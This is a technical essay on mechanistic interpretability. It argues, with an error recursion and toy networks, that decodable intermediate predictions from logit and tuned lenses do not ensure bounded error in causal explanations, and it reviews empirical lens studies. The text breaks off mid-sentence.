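# Why decodable intermediate predictions do not guarantee bounded error in mechanistic explanations

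## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the long-term agenda of the team at the AI company Anthropic as a full understanding of a model's mechanisms: researchers break the network into interpretable components and describe how these interact to support its behavior. (The same post moves the team's priorities toward nearer-term safety work.)

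Some tools produce readings, which are guesses about a model's final output based on the state of a middle layer. Other work produces causal accounts, which are simplified descriptions of a model's steps that predict what happens when somebody changes a step. Readings often succeed, and people sometimes take their success as evidence for a separate claim, that a causal account of the same model will stay accurate from layer to layer.

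### Layers, lenses and causal accounts

A language model of the transformer type takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Write $h_\ell$ for these vectors, all tokens together, after $\ell$ layers. Then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell),$$

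where $f_\ell$ is the layer's own computation. It consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the two ends of the process. At the first layer the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

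A lens reads a prediction from a model's intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the model's own final readout, unchanged, to a middle layer, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The tuned lens first applies a learned affine correction (a matrix and a constant vector) for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects the coordinates using the average effect of a middle layer on the final one. They note that applying it amounts to replacing all the later layers with a single linear map. Much the same holds for the other two lenses, so a lens can give the right answer without describing what the skipped layers do.

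Researchers commonly score a lens by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This is the average over tokens of log(final probability / lens probability), weighted by the final probabilities. Identical distributions score zero. If the model ends up giving two candidate words 90% and 10%, and the lens gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.23. The score compares only the distributions, not the states that produce them. Most models normalize the residual stream before the unembedding, so doubling a vector's length gives a very different state but practically the same prediction.

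Suppose a model completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the" with "yen". A causal account might hold that the first ten layers compute the country and later layers retrieve its currency. To test this, one can replace the part of the tenth-layer state that supposedly holds the country with the same part from a run about Mexico City. If the account is right, the output should change to "peso". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) scores an account by the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the account's prediction.

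### What each claim covers

The explanation error is the distance between the state or output that a causal account predicts and the one the model produces. It stays bounded across depth if a single number caps it at every layer. This claim has little content until someone specifies how to measure the distance, the inputs, the permitted interventions, and whether the cap applies to the average or the worst case.

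Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define approximation error for causal models of any kind. They compare two ways of reaching the same coarse description. One is to intervene on the detailed system, run it, and translate the result into the terms of the account. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the account. In the strictest version, the error is the largest distance between the two results over all allowed interventions and all inputs. A looser version averages over the inputs but still takes the worst intervention. Another is the probability that the error reaches some threshold. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because it depends on what the user of the account cares about.

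These choices matter because an account that is exact on 99 inputs and off by 50 units on the hundredth has an average error of 0.5 and a worst-case error of 50. A low error can also be worthless. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives the example of a trivial "singleton" model, which has zero error by definition but carries no information.

With those choices made explicit, the two claims read as follows.

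The *readability claim* is that, for a given intermediate layer, there is a lens whose predicted distribution is within a stated KL divergence of the model's final output, on average over ordinary inputs.

The *accuracy claim* is that the causal account predicts the model's state to within a stated distance at every layer, for every input in a stated set and every intervention in a stated set. The set of interventions includes the case of no intervention.

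Replacing "every input" with an average weakens the accuracy claim and makes the two claims' quantifiers look more alike, but the claims still concern different states. A lens reads states that the undisturbed model reached on an ordinary input. A causal account runs forward from its own predictions, so after a slight mistake at layer 10, its description of layer 11 starts from a state the model never reached. Each layer then enlarges or shrinks the existing error, and the account adds new errors of its own. Interventions also put the model into states that it might never reach by itself. The accuracy claim therefore depends on how the layers act on these other states, which the readability claim does not cover.

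### How a small change grows

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change to the residual stream entering the layer changes the layer's output. For a residual layer, it is the identity matrix plus the derivative of $f_\ell$. The identity term passes the change through unaltered, and the derivative term adds the resulting change in $f_\ell$.

A Jacobian can stretch some nudges and shrink others. Apply it to every nudge of length one, which together form a sphere, and the results form an ellipsoid. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, so the largest singular value is the strongest stretch that any direction undergoes. Across several layers one multiplies the Jacobians and takes the singular values of the product. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses this to define the finite-time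 Lyapunov exponent over $K$ layers,

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma_{\max}(J_K \cdots J_2 J_1),$$

where $J_1$ to $J_K$ are the Jacobians along the path that the model takes and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The exponent is an average growth rate per layer. Zero means that even the most strongly stretched nudge ends at its original length. A negative value means that all nudges shrink.

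The layers' Jacobians have to be multiplied together before their stretch is measured. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), which concerns a loop that feeds a model's output back into it, relies on the general inequality that the stretch over several steps is at most the product of the largest stretches of the single steps. This upper bound may be far too high, because the next layer may shrink the direction that the last one stretched.

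Chaos is ordinarily defined for systems that run without end. It requires a positive Lyapunov exponent, which is the growth rate of a disturbance in the limit of infinitely many steps (a positive exponent alone is not quite enough). Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that a transformer has finitely many layers, so this limit does not exist for depth. Farid gives the usual range as 6 to about 100 layers. The customary way of estimating the exponent also breaks down in the shallowest models. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) averages the growth over depth after discarding the first five layers as a transient, which would leave only one layer to average in a six-layer model.

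The sign of the exponent is also less informative in a finite network than its size and the number of layers, because an explanation's error depends on the total growth factor. At an exponent of 0.1, the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of 1.8 over 6 layers and about 22,000 over 100. Calling a transformer "chaotic" or "not chaotic" across depth is shorthand that omits this factor.

### The argument from smoothness

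The argument from readable states to accurate explanations relies on the claim that a model's states change smoothly from layer to layer. Its parts come from several sources and together make a respectable case.

The argument starts from the update rule, by which each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. It assumes that each addition is small relative to the vector already there. Farid reads the rule as an Euler step, a basic way to approximate the solution of a differential equation in short increments. On that reading the state follows a nearly continuous path, though Farid adds that whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as depth grows depends on how it was initialized and scaled. Lens readings fit this account well. In the earlier lens studies that Ostrow and colleagues summarize, the decoded predictions improve gradually from layer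 to layer, which would be unlikely if the computation changed wildly between layers.

The strongest support for the claim that networks do not depend sensitively on their inputs comes from training. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, computes how each weight should change by passing a gradient backward from the output through the layers. It multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same Jacobians that carry a disturbance forward. If those matrices stretched everything enormously, the gradients would explode, and if they shrank everything, the early layers would receive no signal. On this view, networks as people build them today cannot depend sensitively on their inputs, because gradient descent could not have trained them if they did. The one exception is the final choice of a single word among many candidates, where a slight change in the scores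 can change which word is chosen.

Theory partly supports the training premise. Farid recounts 2016 work by Poole and colleagues and by Schoenholz and colleagues on networks with random weights. Depending on how widely the weights vary, two similar inputs either converge as they pass through the layers (order) or separate (chaos), and gradient descent can train very deep networks only near the boundary between the two regimes. The support is limited because these results describe networks before training has changed their weights, and because they favor the boundary, where differences neither die out nor explode, over the interior of the ordered regime.

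These premises are meant to show that a trained transformer is not chaotic across depth. If so, small errors in an explanation stay small, and an explanation that is nearly right about each layer is nearly right about the whole model.

A stronger version appeals to linearity. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a self-described "pretty speculative" essay, suggests that finding the right directions inside a network would let someone amplify, remove or mix its representations straightforwardly. If networks really were linear, knowledge about ordinary states would carry over to disturbed ones, because a linear map responds to a given change in the same way from any starting point. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes the common opinion that the residual stream is linear and that this gives validity to tools like the logit lens. The updates are additive, which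 is a weaker property because the term a layer adds can still depend nonlinearly on the current state.

### Sensitivity as a barrier to explanation

Other writers start from the nonlinearity and conclude the opposite. In its broadest form, their view is that quality and interpretability conflict, so the best models will be uninterpretable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* presents this view in order to answer it.

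Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, describe sensitivity as one of three obstacles built into large models, along with scale and the untraceable influence of training data. They argue that small changes to the phrasing of an input, to internal states or to the training process can cascade through a deep stack of nonlinear transformations and lead to significantly different outcomes. A method that returns one fixed explanation per input may therefore give a coherent explanation of behavior that is unstable or accidental.

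Only sensitivity to changes in internal states bears directly on the accuracy claim, and Tan and Liu offer the least evidence for this kind of sensitivity. They mention that networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can arrive at different internal representations. *The Butterfly Effect* similarly shows that tiny perturbations early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this effect fades quickly as training goes on. But these differences are between two trained networks, and the layers of either one might still damp any disturbance to its internal states. Tan and Liu's other example is the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This is a failure to generalize from one sentence to another and doesn't involve a small change growing.

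Nonlinearity alone does not determine whether errors grow, either. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes the high sensitivity of deep networks to nonlinearity, which it also calls a prerequisite for their learning complex patterns. But in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, the effect depends on which nonlinear function dominates: Tanh gives an ordered phase, in which disturbances shrink, and Swish gives a chaotic one. Measurements are needed to tell which phase a trained language model resembles, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signatures of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of such models.

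In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object on different grounds. They class AI models with the weather and the brain as complex systems, which scientists study through high-level patterns instead of tracing each molecule or neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behavior into a paragraph. They argue that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. These points do not show that errors grow from layer to layer, since a network could damp every disturbance and still be too intricate for a short description. But the point about edge cases counts against the worst-case form of the accuracy claim, because a short account may be right on average and badly wrong on rare inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep much of their behavior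 after researchers remove entire layers, and they treat this robustness as a reason to study a model's organization before its parts.

### The step in question

The inference from the path a model takes to nearby paths remains in dispute. Small updates and steadily improving lens readings describe states that the model visits on ordinary inputs. The training premise covers somewhat more, since Jacobians describe the immediate surroundings of those states. But backpropagation only requires the gradients it computes to stay moderate in size, and a product of Jacobians can meet that requirement while strongly stretching some direction that barely affects the loss. The explanation error stays bounded only if this stretching is limited in the directions in which the causal account goes wrong, and at the states to which its mistakes or an experimenter's interventions lead.

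## A constructed network with perfect readings and growing explanation error

Small errors in a causal explanation stay small only if the layers do not amplify them. A short derivation gives the exact condition. Toy networks with two or three coordinates then show that this condition can fail even when a lens gives perfect readings, and can hold even when the lens is useless.

### The error recursion

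Let $F_\ell$ be the whole of layer $\ell$, so $h_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(h_\ell)$, and let $G_\ell$ be the causal account's version of that layer. The account starts from the correct state and then applies each $G_\ell$ to its own previous prediction, so $\hat h_{\ell+1} = G_\ell(\hat h_\ell)$. Its error after $\ell$ layers is the distance $e_\ell = \lVert \hat h_\ell - h_\ell \rVert$.

Adding and subtracting $F_\ell(\hat h_\ell)$, the state that the real layer would produce from the account's input, splits the difference after the next layer into two parts:

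$$\hat h_{\ell+1} - h_{\ell+1} = \big[G_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - F_\ell(\hat h_\ell)\big] + \big[F_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)\big].$$

The first bracket is the fresh error, and $d_\ell$ is a cap on its length. The second is the old error after its passage through the real layer. If the layer stretches the distance between any two states by at most a factor $K_\ell$ (its Lipschitz constant), the second bracket is no longer than $K_\ell e_\ell$. Hence

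$$e_{\ell+1} \le K_\ell\, e_\ell + d_\ell.$$

Over three layers, starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives $e_3 \le K_2K_1d_0 + K_2d_1 + d_2$. Over $n$ layers it gives

$$e_n \le \sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1} \Big(\prod_{j=\ell+1}^{n-1} K_j\Big)\, d_\ell .$$

Each fresh error appears once in the sum, multiplied by the stretch factors of all later layers. If every layer has the same stretch factor $K$ and fresh error $d$, the sum over $n$ layers is $d(K^n-1)/(K-1)$, or $nd$ when $K = 1$. When $K$ is below 1, the sum never exceeds $d/(1-K)$ at any depth.

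This bound depends only on the fresh errors and on how the layers act on the account's states $\hat h_\ell$, not on lens accuracy.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive a recursion of this form for a complete transformer. Their new errors come from numerical rounding rather than a faulty explanation, but later layers pass on both in the same way. In their bound, a block's stretch factor is 1 plus a term that shrinks as the residual stream vector gets longer, because normalization divides the vector by its length and so reduces the effect of a disturbance of fixed size. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers if the vector does not lengthen with depth, but only as a power of depth if its length grows in proportion to depth. Shrinking the weights in proportion to depth would keep the error bounded, but Budzinskiy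 and colleagues note that this impedes training and that practitioners avoid it.

The recursion, applied backward from the last layer, gives an error tolerance for each layer. Suppose that $K = 1.1$ over 80 layers, and that the final error may be at most 0.01, with each layer contributing equally to it. The last layer can then have an error of 0.000125, and the first an error of about 0.00000007. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) sets tolerances in the same way in a proof that approximates one transformer by parts of a larger one. Those tolerances shrink by a factor of $1000L^2/C$ with each layer closer to the input, where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant.

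The derivation also relies on the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. The KL divergence, the usual score for a lens, violates it. For example, if three descriptions give a word the probabilities 1%, 0.01% and $e^{-1000}$, the divergence is about 0.04 from the first to the second and 0.10 from the second to the third, but 9.9 from the first to the third. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) constructs causal models in which two successive simplifications each introduce very little KL divergence but together introduce an arbitrarily large amount. Under the error measure that paper proposes, the two steps in one example have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, which is less than their sum. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves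 a similar result, that the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps, provided that the interventions at the different levels match.

These sums apply to a chain of increasingly coarse descriptions of one system, not to a chain of layers. The error measure in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* satisfies the triangle inequality from one level of description to the next, but it does not compose when one mechanism feeds into another. The formula for layers therefore has to keep the stretch factors.

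### A network with exact readings

Take a network whose state has a readable coordinate $r$ and a hidden coordinate $u$. There is no normalization, and the final readout uses $r$ alone. Let $r$ be the difference between the scores of two candidate words, so that the first word's probability is $1/(1+e^{-r})$. Each of $n$ layers leaves $r$ alone and multiplies $u$ by a constant $g$:

$$(r, u) \mapsto (r, g u).$$

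A last step adds $u$ to $r$.

Suppose that $u = 0$ on every input in the data. Each layer then adds the update $(0, (g-1)u)$, which is zero, and the last step also adds zero. The logit lens reads $r$, which is the same at every layer and already has its final value, so the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, throughout.

Now take a causal account that is right about $r$ and nearly right about $u$: it multiplies by $g$ as it should, but adds 0.001 at every layer. The recursion holds with equality, and after $n$ layers the error in $u$ is

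$$0.001\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}.$$

For $g = 1.1$ and $n = 80$ this is about 20.5, and for $g = 1.5$ and $n = 24$ it is about 33.7. The early layers contribute most of the total. In the 80-layer network, the first ten fresh errors account for 12.6 of the 20.5, and the last ten account for 0.016.

The last step passes the error on to the output. If $r = -2$, the model gives the first word a probability of 12%. The account's value is 18.5 instead of $-2$, so it predicts the first word with near certainty and gives the other a probability of less than one in a hundred million.

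Leaving $u$ out of the account doesn't solve the problem. The simpler account is exact on undisturbed inputs, but it fails under interventions, which the accuracy claim also covers. It predicts no change when 0.001 is added to $u$ before the first layer, but the output actually changes by $0.001 \times 1.1^{80}$, about 2.05, which raises the first word's probability from 12% to 51%.

### Small updates and small derivatives

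The size of a layer's update measures how far the layer moves one state, while the update's derivative measures how differently the layer moves two neighboring states. An update that is zero at a point can have any derivative there. In the constructed network, the update is zero on all data, but its derivative in the direction of $u$ is $g - 1$.

Dynamical systems theory has long made this distinction, between a fixed point and a stable fixed point. Farid gives the textbook example of the map $u \mapsto (1-\eta\lambda)u$, which arises when one solves a simple differential equation in steps of size $\eta$. A system that starts at $u = 0$ stays there for any step size. But if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, every other starting point produces growing oscillations. At $\eta\lambda = 2.1$ the map multiplies $u$ by $-1.1$, so the magnitude of $u$ grows at the same rate as in the 80-layer example while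 its sign alternates.

Conversely, a large update can have a derivative of zero. For example, if a layer adds 100 to every state, the update doesn't vary with the state.

Small updates would be good evidence if they were small everywhere. Two states that each move by at most 0.001 per layer can separate by at most 0.002 per layer, or 0.16 over 80 layers, plus any new errors the explanation adds. This holds even for a layer such as $x \mapsto x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$, which doubles very small differences near $x = 0$, because the doubling stops as the differences grow. The limit does not apply to the constructed network because its updates are zero only on the data and grow in proportion to $u$ away from it. Measuring updates on ordinary inputs would not reveal this growth.

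### Whether the silent coordinate is contrived

A trained network is unlikely to keep one coordinate at exactly zero on all data and amplify it anyway. But a quantity can be zero on all data without any coordinate being silent. Replace $u$ with two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, that both store the same fact about the input, say how formal the text is. Let each layer compute

$$p \mapsto p + \tfrac{g-1}{2}(p - q), \qquad q \mapsto q - \tfrac{g-1}{2}(p - q),$$

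and let the last step add $p - q$ to $r$. The layer preserves the average of the two and multiplies their difference by $g$. On the data $p$ equals $q$, so all updates are zero, the two copies cancel at the end and the logit lens is exact, as before. Yet both coordinates vary from input to input, and a researcher looking for formality would find it in either one. An account that is off by 0.001 per layer in $p$ but right about $q$ again ends up wrong by 20.5 at $g = 1.1$. If it erred equally in both, the difference would stay at zero and nothing would grow.

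Algebraically, this is the first network again, with $p - q$ in the role of $u$. Such a difference also occurs in a real language model, though in the loop that feeds the model's output back to it, not across its layers. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* couples two copies of this loop so that each receives a mixture of its own output and the other's. If the copies start in the same state, they stay identical and write the same text. If they start slightly apart, the difference grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the coupling and on how chaotic a single loop is. In one setting, theory predicted that typical small differences would shrink, but five to ten times in 10,000 steps the difference burst from about $10^{-14}$ to above $10^{-3}$.

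In the same loop, the reading can be stable even when the state is sensitive to small changes. In 65 of 182 chaotic runs along one line of settings, the most probable token followed an exactly repeating cycle for 2,000 steps while the state moved chaotically. The probabilities varied, so a KL score would have detected some of this motion, but comparing only the most probable tokens would have missed it.

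Mistakes in an explanation also tend to produce states unlike those the model reaches on real inputs. Real states satisfy many constraints like $p = q$, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, a mistaken state will rarely satisfy all of them by chance. Interventions have the same effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and influences behavior under an intervention. The coordinate $u$ fits this definition.

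A departure from natural states can be harmless, since later layers may ignore its direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) contrasts harmless departures with pernicious ones, which produce the intended behavior through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. According to the paper, Makelov and colleagues built a pernicious case, and Wu and colleagues examined how often such cases arise in practice. This is hard to determine in a real network because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

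A better objection to the example is that the network would be hard to train, because backpropagation through its 80 layers would multiply the gradient at $r$ by about 2,048 on its way back to $u$ at the first layer. But this gradient disappears if the last step adds $\max(0, u - 1)$ to $r$ instead of $u$. This function is a ReLU, one of the most common components of neural networks, with a threshold of 1. On the data, $u$ is zero, which is below the threshold, so no gradient reaches it from the output. The account's error in $u$ still grows to 20.5, which puts the output off by 19.5. Gradient descent on this data would neither build such a pathway nor remove it. The example therefore proves that an explanation can have a large error even when gradients are moderate and readings are perfect, but it doesn't show how common this is.

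### Unreadable layers that do no harm

Readings can also fail when the explanation error does not grow. Suppose the state has two coordinates, every layer rotates it by 90 degrees, and the final readout uses the first coordinate. A logit lens then reads the right answer at only one layer in every four. Two layers later it reads the answer with the wrong sign, and at the other two layers it reads the other coordinate, which may be unrelated to the answer.

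Rotations preserve distances, so $K = 1$ at every layer. An account that errs by 0.001 per layer is off by at most $80 \times 0.001 = 0.08$ after 80 layers. The updates are still large, since a quarter turn moves a state by 1.41 times its length.

A tuned lens would correct the readings, because the layers after any given point amount to a fixed rotation. The lens's learned matrix could apply the same rotation and match the output exactly.

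The tuned lens also fails if the network stores the answer in a form that no affine map can extract. Let the answer $b$ and an unrelated input feature $s$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The network stores the pair $(s, sb)$, carries it unchanged through 80 layers, and multiplies the two numbers at the end, which gives $s^2b = b$. Every weighted sum of $s$ and $sb$ is uncorrelated with $b$, so the best an affine correction followed by a linear readout can do is predict 50% for each answer on every input. The explanation error remains small, at most 0.08 in total before the multiplication and at most 0.12 after it.

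A more flexible lens could multiply the two numbers and recover $b$. But a lens that can be any map can compute the same function as the remaining layers, so it can predict the output exactly for every deterministic network, chaotic or not. The claim that intermediate states are readable is therefore informative only for a restricted class of lenses, such as affine ones. This restriction concerns how simply a state encodes the answer, not how much the later layers amplify an error.

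### Worst-case and typical growth

The recursion gives an upper bound that can be far above the actual error, because it assumes that each layer amplifies the existing error by the maximum factor and that the new error always points in the same direction as the existing error.

In the feedback loop of *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, the maximum single-step stretches in chaotic runs suggest growth by a factor of about 20 per step, but the measured growth was about 1.35 per step. Multiplying the derivatives of eight successive steps before measuring the stretch removes most of this overestimate. Layers behave similarly in the two small models Farid measured, where the stretched directions of consecutive layers became less aligned during training.

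Budzinskiy and colleagues tested their bound on rounding error by running GPT-2 XL on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, at its standard numerical precision and at a higher one, and taking the difference as the rounding error. The model's weights are so large that the bound is "practically vacuous". The measured error was far smaller than the bound, though in the trained model it grew exponentially with depth, at a slow rate. With random weights, it grew more slowly than exponentially.

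Fresh errors can also cancel. If each is independently as likely to be positive as negative, their squares add up instead of their sizes. The table compares the two cases for fresh errors of 0.001 in the stretched direction.

| Stretch per layer | Layers | Error if all signs agree | Typical error if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.010 | 0.0023 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 0.080 | 0.0089 |
| 1.1 | 80 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
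| 1.5 | 24 | 33.7 | 15.1 |

Cancellation between errors helps most when the network doesn't stretch them. When errors grow exponentially, a few early ones dominate the total, and the rest are too small to cancel them. High dimension also gives only limited help. In a state with 10,000 coordinates, an error in a random direction has only about a hundredth of its length along any one stretched direction, but if that component grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, it becomes about 100 times larger in 48 layers.

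Errors in an explanation are also less likely to cancel out than rounding errors, because an explanation that leaves out a mechanism tends to err in the same direction every time the mechanism operates.

Two experiments on trained transformers give conflicting evidence about whether errors grow across layers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected hardware-style faults into three language models, one block at a time, and measured their accuracy on question-answering tests. In the model Phi, accuracy stayed between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, but fell to between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in any of the last three. If the network amplified errors, early faults should reduce accuracy most, so this pattern suggests damping, which the paper attributes to the activation functions and residual connections. However, accuracy can miss errors in the internal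 state, which can change a lot without changing the model's preferred answer.

*Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) replaced the attention in a trained transformer with an approximation that takes less compute, keeping the original weights. This is closer to what an explanation does than damaging a component. Accuracy began at 0.07 and recovered after a small amount of further training. The study attributes the need for retraining to small errors that later layers amplify, even where the approximation of attention is tight. Retraining can compensate for such errors in a working model, but it can't fix an explanation because it changes the model being explained.

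### Premises that would make the inference valid

A proof of bounded error needs a cap on the fresh errors and a cap on what the later layers do to them. The second cap need not come from single-layer maxima. Imagine running the account for the first $\ell$ layers and the real model for the rest. Moving the switch from account to model one layer later changes the final state by exactly one fresh error, as transformed by the layers after it. If those layers, taken together, never stretch a fresh error by more than a factor $C$, then

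$$e_n \le C\,(d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_{n-1}).$$

With a fresh error of 0.001 at each of 80 layers, this gives 0.08 for $C = 1$ and 0.8 for $C = 10$. The same argument applies to the state at any intermediate layer.

The factor $C$ only has to cover directions in which the account errs. In the network with two copies of a fact, an account that always errs equally in $p$ and $q$ is safe for any value of $g$. But $C$ has to hold over every state the account can produce, including states after an intervention. Jacobians at natural states are not enough to establish this. In the ReLU network, the derivative of the output with respect to $u$ is zero on all the data, yet the output is off by 19.5 elsewhere.

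Bounding the stretch near the states that the model reaches can be enough to cover every state that the account can produce, because the bound keeps the account nearby. Suppose that each layer's stretch is at most 1 within a distance of 0.08 of the states that the model reaches. If the account makes a fresh error of 0.001 at each layer, the errors add up to at most 0.08 over 80 layers, so the account stays within this neighborhood and the stretch outside it doesn't matter. For interventions, the neighborhood must also surround the disturbed runs. Checking sampled states can make the bound plausible, but only a formal proof can establish it for every state in the neighborhood.

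These premises yield the bound whether or not any lens works. A lens could contribute to the argument if it stayed accurate on the account's mistaken states as well as on natural ones. Suppose that a linear lens predicts the model's final scores to within $\varepsilon$ from every such state, and that it stretches differences by at most $M$. A fresh error of size $d$ can then change the final scores by at most $Md + 2\varepsilon$, because the lens reading changes by at most $Md$ and is off by at most $\varepsilon$ both with and without the error. Summing over the layers bounds the error in the output, but not in the intermediate states. The logit lens in the constructed network does not meet the accuracy condition. When $u$ is 0.001 before the first layer, the lens still reads $r$, but the output is $r + 2.05$.

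## What lenses read from the layers of real language models

The logit lens was exact by design in the constructed network. In trained language models, a lens's accuracy varies with the model, the layer and the kind of lens. Some studies also check whether the directions a lens relies on affect the model's output, which tests the accuracy claim more directly than prediction scores do.

### The logit lens

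The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token. A matrix $W$ converts each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary into such a vector at the start, and its transpose serves as the unembedding.

To read layer 12, one takes the vector that the layer outputs for a token, normalizes it, multiplies it by the transpose of $W$ to get scores, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. These steps require no training.

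nostalgebraist ran the lens on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, the middle layers often gave a good guess, and the later layers refined it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top guess was first "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive". The KL divergence from the final distribution fell gradually over the layers and was often low well before the end.

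The post gives two reasons for this pattern. A residual layer can easily leave the existing coordinates unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors spreading a change over many layers. But the pattern isn't inevitable. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, much like the rotating network described earlier. It would compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would no longer work.

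The apparent smoothness also depends on the measure used. In the first plots, the distribution seemed to jump away from the input token after one layer and then approach the output steadily. Commenters suggested also measuring the divergence from the input, and by that measure the jump was far smaller. The argument from smoothness relies on picturing the distribution as following a path through some space, a picture nostalgebraist concluded was misleading because KL divergence is not a distance.

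GPT-2 also used information that the lens did not show. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word far down its list until the last few layers. Readings at the position of the first "plasma" suggest that the model had preserved the word there. A lens reads one token's vector at a time, so it misses whatever attention will later bring in from other tokens. A causal account of the repetition has to include that attention step. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows some of what is going on but not all of it.

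### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked less well on models released after GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT 125M. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token. On a sample prompt for GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

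Even where the logit lens gave sensible words, it was biased toward some words over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's distribution over all positions in a dataset, averaging the model's final distribution the same way, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, by 0.0068 bits.

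The tuned lens corrects two likely causes of these failures. In a model with $L$ layers, one can write the final scores in terms of the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} f_j(h_j)\Big]\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is the normalization and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. If the later updates are far from zero on average, the readout then receives a vector unlike any it normally gets. Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$. They also found that the coordinates drift as the distance between layers increases, so they added a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to convert from one layer's coordinates to those of the last:

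$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U.$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity, so the lens begins as a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

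The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and lower perplexity on all the model families tested, which included models with up to 20 billion parameters. (Perplexity measures how poorly a distribution predicts the actual next token.) A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna, and on conversations there was no significant difference.

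A good early reading can still disagree with the model's final answer. When the prompt contained wrongly labeled examples, the tuned lens's accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at about 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, then fell to chance by the last layer. A causal account would need to explain how the later layers replaced a better answer with a worse one, which the early reading does not show.

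### Whether the lens and the model use the same directions

A trained lens could match the output by using features that happen to go along with the answer but play no part in how the model computes it. Belrose and colleagues devised a method called causal basis extraction to check for this. To erase a direction $v$ from a state, they set the state's component along $v$ to its average over the dataset. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ that maps states to predictions is then

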